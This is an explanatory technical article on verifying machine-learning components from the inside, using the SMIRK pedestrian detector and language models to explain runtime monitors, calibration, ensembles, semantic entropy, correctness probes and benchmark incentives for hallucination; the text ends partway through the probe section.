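# Verifying AI Systems from the Inside: Measuring Uncertainty, Detecting Malfunction and Steering Behaviour

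## What it means to verify a learned component from the inside

Verification means gathering evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long done this for brakes, aircraft controls and ordinary software, whose behaviour follows from a written design. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of written rules, and the established methods of mathematical proof and testing are poorly suited to it. The architectural approach adds devices, inside the component or around it, that measure or intervene. These can estimate how uncertain an output is, raise an alarm when an input differs from the training data, or change the numbers inside the component while it runs.

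Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe a pedestrian detector they built for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When radar finds an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network finds one. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but so can "ghost braking" for a traffic cone, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team therefore required the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres.

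### Why proof and testing fall short

These limits are less precise than they look, because they rest on the word "pedestrian", which nobody can define in terms of pixels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same point about a car in an image, and concludes that the training examples serve as the component's specification, which is therefore always incomplete. Engineers instead use substitutes that a computer can check. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, start from a requirement to identify pedestrians "in their correct position". They translate it into a rule that the box the network draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person.

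SMIRK's team used a different substitute. They divided the area shared by the drawn box and the true box by the total area the two cover, and required a ratio of at least 0.5. In one of their examples the ratio was 0.3, so they counted the image as a false detection. But the box contained a real person, and braking would have been the right response if that person had been on a collision course.

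Testing has a different problem, the number of possible inputs. SMIRK's team described pedestrian scenarios by six features, such as walking speed and crossing angle, with three to six coarse values for each, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, aiming to cover every pair of values from different features. Each scenario also fits many different images. If each of the camera's 752 × 480 pixels holds three colour values with 256 levels, the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits. Each test checks one image, so to conclude anything about the rest, an engineer has to assume that similar images lead to similar outputs. For neural networks, that assumption sometimes fails after tiny changes to the pixels.

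A proof would remove the need for the assumption. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task as showing that, for a network *f*, a property ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds for every input *x* in a set *X*. For example, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph by only small changes to its pixels, and ψ might require that the output remain "pedestrian". The usual tools pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

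The calculated ranges widen beyond the true ones as they pass through the network. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a network adds their sum to their difference. The answer is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple range method treats the sum and the difference as unrelated and gives a range of −4 to 4. That range is safe because it contains every true value, but it may be too wide to prove the property. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

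Proof now works well on problems small enough for it to handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool proved or refuted 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. But the competition's benchmarks show how much designers must shrink a problem first. The vision transformers had two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters (numbers set during training), and the object detector had a much smaller core than the original. One image classifier did have 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 properties to check allowed only a single pixel to change.

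*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports about 54 seconds of computation per sample for a transformer with 265,000 parameters. Large language models, which are also transformers, have billions. Besides size, the other obstacle is that a proof about images close to one photograph of a pedestrian does not extend to the same pedestrian in a different coat.

### The third route and its parts

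Proof covers every input in a set but needs a modest network and a formal property, while testing works on any network but covers only the inputs somebody tried. The architectural approach starts from the input that has actually arrived. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, divide the methods in much the same way, into symbolic verification, testing and "runtime verification". The approaches also rely on one another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime safety envelopes where nobody can completely verify the perception component, because engineers can then focus formal reasoning on the conditions for safe operation. A monitor is any device that computes a warning score while the model runs, and it needs to be verified too. According to the same paper, engineers must check any candidate monitor against the property it was derived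 from.

The architectural approach involves three tasks. Measuring uncertainty means giving each output a number for how uncertain it is, so that the car can slow down when the network scores "pedestrian" only slightly higher than "no pedestrian". Detecting malfunction means finding signs that the component may be failing, such as activity inside the network that never occurred in training. Influencing behaviour means stopping the component, replacing its output or changing its internal numbers. The first two are often used to decide when to intervene. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that trigger a hand-over to a human operator or to a less capable but safe system.

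### One input through a network

Following the numbers through a neural network helps show where such devices attach. The network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A toy detector might have two inputs, brightness values of 1.0 and 0.5 from two patches of an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. A second unit, with weights −1 and 1, computes −1 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The numbers 1.5 and 0 are the layer's activations, and the vector containing them is its hidden state.

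The last layer combines the activations into one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer:

- pedestrian: 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0 − 1 = 2
- no pedestrian: −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 + 1.5 = 0

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For logits *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the probability of answer *i* is

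*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here that gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 for "pedestrian" and 0.12 for "no pedestrian".

Reading 0.88 as the network's confidence requires care, for three reasons. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 102 and 100 would also give 0.88. The probabilities always add up to one, so even for an image of pure static, the full probability is divided between the two answers. And we can only tell whether outputs of 0.88 are right 88% of the time (calibration) by counting how often they are right.

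A language model uses the same parts to process text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the final token of "The pedestrian crossed the", the model starts from a stored vector for "the", often several thousand numbers long, and each layer adds a correction to it. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens such as "pedestrian" and "crossed", and a second step passes the result through a small network much like the toy above. The vector that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The system then picks a next token, perhaps "road", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

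Some uncertainty measures use only the model's output probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, and steering changes the activations while the model runs.

The toy network can give a wrong answer in two different ways. It may run exactly as built and still miss a person, because its weights produce the wrong logits for that image. The computation itself may also go wrong. For example, a memory error could flip the sign of one weight, so that the first unit uses −2 instead of 2. The unit's activation would then drop from 1.5 to 0, the logits would become −1 and 1.5, and the probability of "pedestrian" would fall from 0.88 to 0.08.

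Rueß and Burton note that safety engineers used to worry mainly about random hardware failures and design faults such as software bugs. The car industry now has a separate safety standard for hazards that arise when everything works as intended. The difference affects the choice of device, because running the network on the same image again on sound hardware removes the effect of a temporary memory error but repeats the network's own mistake.

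### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose a monitor gives every image a warning score between 0 and 1, and engineers later determine which images the pedestrian detector got right. The counts below are invented.

| Warning score | Detector was wrong | Detector was right |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 135 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

To act on the score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. At 0.8, the monitor catches 60 of the 100 failures (true positives) and misses 40 (false negatives), so its false negative rate is 40%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless cases (false positives), so its false positive rate is 5%. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both rates. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts the false negative rate to 10% but raises the false positive rate to 20%.

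AUROC sums up the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For the table, treating scores in the same band as ties, it is

0.6 × 0.975 + 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89

In the first term, 0.6 is the share of failures in the top band, and 0.975 is the chance that a failure in that band outranks a random success.

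An AUROC of 0.89 does not depend on how rare failures are. In the table, one image in ten is a failure, and 57% of the alarms above 0.8 are real. If only one image in a thousand were a failure, with the same error rates, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but about 1% of those alarms would be real.

The meaning of "positive" also depends on the component. For a monitor it means a warning, and for the pedestrian detector it means a pedestrian. SMIRK's team counted false positives per image because a detector has no sensible count of true negatives, since every empty patch of road would be one.

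### Two sources of uncertainty

A detector can have two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The National Academies give the example of a camera that cannot see around a corner. A million more photographs from the same position would not show who is standing there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a detector trained only on adults has epistemic uncertainty about children.

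SMIRK comes close to that second case and shows how hard the two can be to separate in practice. The team used the simulator's child figures only in the final verification images, not in training. In groups of about 69,000 of these images each, the detector missed children in 4,126 images, men in 54 and women in 74. The uncertainty could be epistemic, because the detector had not been trained on children, or aleatoric, because most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away and a child at that distance fills only a handful of pixels. Borg and colleagues favour the pixel explanation. Retraining with images of children would help to decide between the two.

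### When a score counts as evidence

A warning score or an intervention counts as evidence that a system meets a requirement only if an argument connects it to that requirement under the conditions in which the system will run. Hawkins and colleagues define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and the argument is usually the hard part.

SMIRK has its own monitor, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. On the verification images, the detector alone produced false detections within 80 metres at a rate of 0.21%, twice the limit. Adding the monitor cut that rate to 0.015% but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to about 3.2%, still under the 7% limit.

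With the monitor, the system met a requirement it had failed without it. This is real evidence for these images, but it is narrower than it looks. Of the 2,762 additional misses across all distances, 2,546 were men, which the overall rate does not show. The unfamiliar objects were plain shapes such as cones and pyramids. The National Academies point out that any error rate for a novelty detector assumes that future novelties will resemble those in the test, which nobody can check before deployment.

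An intervention also has to achieve its purpose. SMIRK began braking at the first possible frame in all 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of the two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second by the moment of impact.

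## Uncertainty from output probabilities and repeated answers

The easiest measure of uncertainty to obtain comes from the softmax probability that a classifier already computes for each possible answer. Engineers can take the largest probability as the classifier's confidence, which was 0.88 for the toy pedestrian detector.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

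*p*(*y* = *ŷ* | *C* = *q*) = *q*

where *y* is the model's answer, *ŷ* the correct answer and *C* the confidence. In words, of all the answers with confidence *q*, a share *q* should be right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score departs from this. Two answers seldom have exactly the same confidence, so engineers sort answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. They then compare each bin's average confidence *c*ᵢ with the share of its answers that are right, *a*ᵢ, and weight the gap by the number of answers in the bin, *n*ᵢ, out of *N* in total:

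ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, and the ECE is also 0.2 if there are no other answers. Adding 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right, halves the ECE to 0.1, although the first 100 are as overconfident as before.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for identifying errors. A detector that is right on 90% of images and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every image has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Averages can also hide differences between groups. If 100 detections have a confidence of 0.7 and 70 are right, the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even if the detector was right about all 50 adults and only 20 of the 50 children.

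Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for a badly calibrated network. It divides every logit by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The toy detector's logits were 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 they give a confidence of 0.88, as before. A temperature of 2 halves them to 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.73. Engineers choose the temperature *T* on labelled examples kept out of training, usually by minimising the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With two possible answers, lowering a confidence of 0.9 to 0.7 requires a temperature of about 2.6.

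Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change the top answer or the accuracy. With two possible answers, it also keeps the images in the same order by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same and the corrected confidence values are no better at identifying failures.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were overconfident, while a small network of 1990s design was fairly well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, cut this to 0.013.

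### Disagreement between networks

A probability of 0.5 from one network may mean that the image is unclear or that the network has learned nothing about images of that kind. Comparing several networks helps to distinguish these cases. There are two ways to get these networks, and one takes more computation than the other.

The method that takes less computation uses dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero on each pass so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves it on, runs the same input many times and averages the outputs.

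In the toy detector, a dropout rate of 10% would remove the first unit's activation in about one pass out of ten, giving a probability of 0.08 for "pedestrian". In the other passes, dropout normally scales the surviving activation up from 1.5 to 1.67 to keep the average activation unchanged, which gives a probability of 0.92. The average probability over many passes is about 0.84, and the spread between passes adds information that a single pass can't provide.

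Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) estimated uncertainty with a deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. The networks tend to agree where the training data determines the answer and can differ more elsewhere. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

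Entropy turns the disagreement into a number. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

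Expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies and serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is what remains. It measures how much the members disagree, and serves as the epistemic part. Here are three cases with two networks:

| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
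| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first two cases the average is 0.5 and the total is 0.69 nats, so a system that used only the average could not distinguish them. Splitting the total shows the difference. When both networks give 0.5, none of the total comes from disagreement, and the uncertainty is attributed to an unclear image. When one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, about 0.64 nats come from their disagreement, which more training data might resolve.

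The third case is the dangerous one because, if the image shows a traffic cone, both networks are wrong and the epistemic part is still zero. Mutual information measures disagreement between networks, which is only a proxy for missing knowledge. For example, five networks trained on the same images, all showing only adults, could all fail to detect the same child.

### Uncertainty under distribution shift

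Engineers fit the temperature and measure the ECE on data collected before deployment, so both values may not hold for inputs unlike that data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the effect of changing the inputs by corrupting test images with noise, blur and similar effects at five strengths. They compared single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and other methods.

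Accuracy fell as the corruption grew, and calibration generally got worse too, because the networks' confidence did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but helped much less under strong corruption, because the temperature that suits clean images is wrong for blurred ones. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

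Later work weakened two conclusions from this period. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer image models, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks), were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift. Large networks are therefore not always overconfident. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on shifted data. On their evidence, much of the ensemble's advantage came from predicting better, and the diversity of its members added little.

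Neither result solves the basic problem that the degree of shift in use is unknown beforehand and that calibration measured on one set of images is weak evidence of calibration on another.

### The probability of a written answer

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and the model gives each one a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For an answer *y* with *T* tokens (here *T* is a length, not a temperature) and a question *x*, multiplying them gives the sequence probability:

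*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

with *t* = *T* for the last token. This costs almost nothing, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. But the product shrinks with every token. An answer of three tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.73, and one of ten tokens at 0.9 each has 0.35, although the model was equally sure of every token. Taking the average log-probability per token removes most of this effect.

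The second problem is that a model's probability for one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". If a model spread its probability evenly over ten such wordings, the entropy over sequences would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even though they all name the same city. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists both problems and adds that sequence likelihood alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

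Users of many commercial models cannot see these probabilities. They have only the text, so they must judge uncertainty from the model's stated confidence and from how much its answers vary.

### Stated confidence

The direct approach is to ask the model how confident it is, for example by telling it to finish its answer with a line such as "Confidence: 78%". A variant called P(True) can be used where token probabilities are available. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

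When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is generated like any other answer and can be wrong in the same way. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The model got 26% right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.64, so it typically claimed to be about 90% confident.

The form of the question made a large difference to calibration. In one variant, the prompt asks for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with confidences that add up to one. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and "none of the above" 0.1. To raise its confidence in one answer, it has to lower its confidence in another. On the same HotpotQA questions, this cut the ECE to 0.20, and to 0.08 when the researchers asked five times and combined the results. The model's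 accuracy barely changed, but its confidence came much closer to its actual success rate.

Wang and Zhang also tested a method that converts phrases of doubt into scores. The scores ranked answers worse than plain numbers did, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.72.

### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times gives a different kind of evidence. If a model gives a new answer each time, it probably does not know. Semantic entropy makes this precise by counting meanings instead of wordings:

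1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A second model usually makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

Two answers are grouped together only if each entails the other. "She was born in Vienna" entails "She was born in Austria", but the reverse does not hold, so these two answers go in separate groups.

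Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one samples. Using the shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be 2.30 nats. Where token probabilities are available, the method can instead sum the sequence probabilities in each cluster. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies these measures to language models that process audio, and uses the name "discrete semantic entropy" for a version over a predefined set of answers.

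Now suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer. They form one cluster with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect errors the model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will keep repeating it however many samples are drawn. The ensemble of two networks that both gave 0.99 failed in the same way.

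High entropy can mislead too. "Who won the cup?" has many correct answers, depending on the cup and the year, so a well-informed model may still give varied answers. Small samples also make the entropy estimate noisy. A meaning with a true probability of 10% is missing from ten samples about 35% of the time, and from five samples about 59% of the time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to wide attention with *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in *Nature*. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. The paper focuses on a narrower class called confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes another variant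 whose name differs by one letter.

The researchers sampled ten answers per question and scored the correctness of a separate answer generated with little randomness. Across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe on the hidden states. They did not claim to detect errors that a model makes consistently.

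Measuring semantic entropy takes about ten generations per question plus the comparisons between answers, although probes can predict it from the hidden states of a single pass.

### How the methods compare in 2026

Semantic entropy is no longer the leader. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four question sets, three with free answers and one with multiple choice, and took five samples wherever a method needed them. These are average results on the free answers:

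| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Confidences over candidate answers, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Confidences over candidate answers, asked five times | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The AUROCs are the better comparison because semantic entropy is not a probability, and computing its ECE requires a fitted conversion. By AUROC, asking one well-designed question did about as well as drawing five samples and clustering them. Combining the two approaches did better than either alone.

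Semantic entropy may have scored lower partly because its clusters are all-or-nothing. SelfCheckGPT, which checks the main answer against each sample and keeps the graded results, reached 0.78 using the same samples.

SteerConf steers the model only through its prompt. It repeats the question with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies three numbers: the average stated confidence, a term that shrinks as the confidences vary more, and the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. If five prompts give confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and four of them produce the same answer, the three numbers are 0.8, 0.90 and 0.8, and the final confidence is 0.58.

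That product can be far too low when a model follows the cautious prompts too closely. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 96% of the questions about a passage of text, yet SteerConf's confidence scores were so low that their ECE was 0.44. Asking once gave an ECE of 0.01 on the same questions. No method was best in every case, so anyone choosing one would have to test it on the model they plan to use.

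The ranking of uncertainty estimators depends even more on the task than on the model, according to Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. They ran 46 estimators, including many that use token probabilities or internal activations, on four tasks and three models. They ranked the estimators for each combination of task and model and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks with the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 across models on the same task.

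Uncertainty worked fairly well for short factual questions. It worked poorly when the model summarised or answered from a document and human annotators marked any statement that the document did not support. This is probably because a model can be rightly confident in a well-known fact that the document never mentions.

For one of the models, Llama 2 13B, response length was the best predictor on this task, with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 estimators. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length barely predicted hallucinations, so its AUROC came mostly from differences between the fifths.

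Plain sequence probability did well for how little computation it needs. Its rankings of responses had correlations of at least 0.78 with those of two more elaborate estimators that were among the best. All three models were old and small by the standards of 2026, so the exact ranking of estimators may not hold for current ones. Even so, the low agreement between tasks is a reason not to choose an estimator based on somebody else's benchmark.

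### What post-training does to calibration

Language models go through two main stages of training, and only the first directly encourages calibration. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "road" follows a phrase 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "road" a probability of 0.7.

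Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses. Suppose a model's evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60 to 40, and a correct answer earns one point. If the model gives A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest at *q* = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time, although A is wrong in 40% of such cases. Ten samples would then be identical and their semantic entropy would be zero. Real post-training is more complicated and seldom goes this far, but it pushes models towards giving the same answer each time, so every method that relies on variation between samples misses more errors.

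OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On a subset of a multiple-choice exam benchmark, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence such models stated was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an ECE around half as large.

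### Why models guess

Even a model with a good internal estimate of its uncertainty may answer when it should not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of this to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Developers who select models by such scores will get models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

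OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini therefore scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

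Kalai and colleagues propose that a test state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to decline.

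*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that already works much like this. It uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test both what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. This matches a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

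The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it failed to answer correctly. The same formula gives 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

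Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rates, 4% each, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it does not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is above 50%.

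The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 51% on the benchmark's earlier version, down from its predecessor's 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* describes a drop of 38 percentage points between two versions of Gemini. GPT-6 Astra's 41-point drop with little new knowledge suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

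The incentives for models to admit uncertainty are still mixed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave "non-hallucination" a weight of 4% in its overall index of model intelligence. It gave a combined 18% to GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues had criticised for giving no credit for "I don't know". It has since replaced that version of the index.

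A low hallucination rate also doesn't necessarily mean few errors. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, but a model can achieve that by declining most questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is the relevant figure for a user who needs to know how many answers will be wrong. Its hallucination rate of more than half is more relevant to whether the model will decline questions it can't answer correctly.

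## Uncertainty read from a model's hidden states

Semantic entropy misses any error that a language model repeats in every sample. Engineers can get around this by measuring uncertainty in the hidden states that lead to the answers. They usually use a probe that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is correct.

### Four places to observe uncertainty

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort methods by the point in the model's computation where they take their measurement. There are four such points, in this order:

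1. Component updates are the separate corrections that the attention units and the small network in each layer add to a token's vector.
2. The hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and all the corrections so far.
3. Token probabilities are what the final weights and softmax compute from the hidden state.
4. Meanings are the probabilities of different answers after an outside judge has clustered the wordings, as for semantic entropy.

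Each point is a fixed function of the one before, so a later point can't contain information that an earlier one lacks, and it usually contains less. Adding up the updates loses information about the individual updates, since 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5. Softmax also loses information. The toy pedestrian detector had a hidden state of (1.5, 0) and gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88. A hidden state of (2.5, 1.5) would give logits of 2.5 and 0.5, and so the same probability. A probe on the hidden state could distinguish these two cases, but a method that uses only the probability could not.

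The information lost by grouping answers by meaning matters only if it bears on the question. When a model gives an opinion, the token probabilities may be spread over many phrasings of one view, and grouping removes these irrelevant differences in wording. Liang and colleagues contrast this with a maths question they put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the uncertainty over meanings was low. But the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, a sign that was not visible in the answers.

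That is one illustrative case, and information can be present without being easy to extract. To see how much a probe could use, the researchers trained probes to predict correctness from features of 20 sampled answers, then added features from the earlier points one at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 with the sampled answers alone. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, adding hidden states raised it to 0.908, and adding component updates raised it to 0.910. The gains were smaller for the other two models on TriviaQA, and close to zero on multiple-choice questions. Hidden states helped most with the model's confident errors.

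So hidden states add only a little for someone who has already generated 20 samples. Their practical advantage is that they require generating only one answer, although training the probe requires labelled examples.

### How to train a correctness probe

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and keep its most likely answer to each.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
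3. Store the hidden state at a chosen token, often the last one of the answer, for every layer under consideration.
4. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, and fit a logistic regression to the training set for each layer.
5. Choose the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on the validation set.
6. Measure that probe once on the test set, and then on questions from a different source.

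For a hidden state *h*, the logistic regression computes

*p*(correct | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

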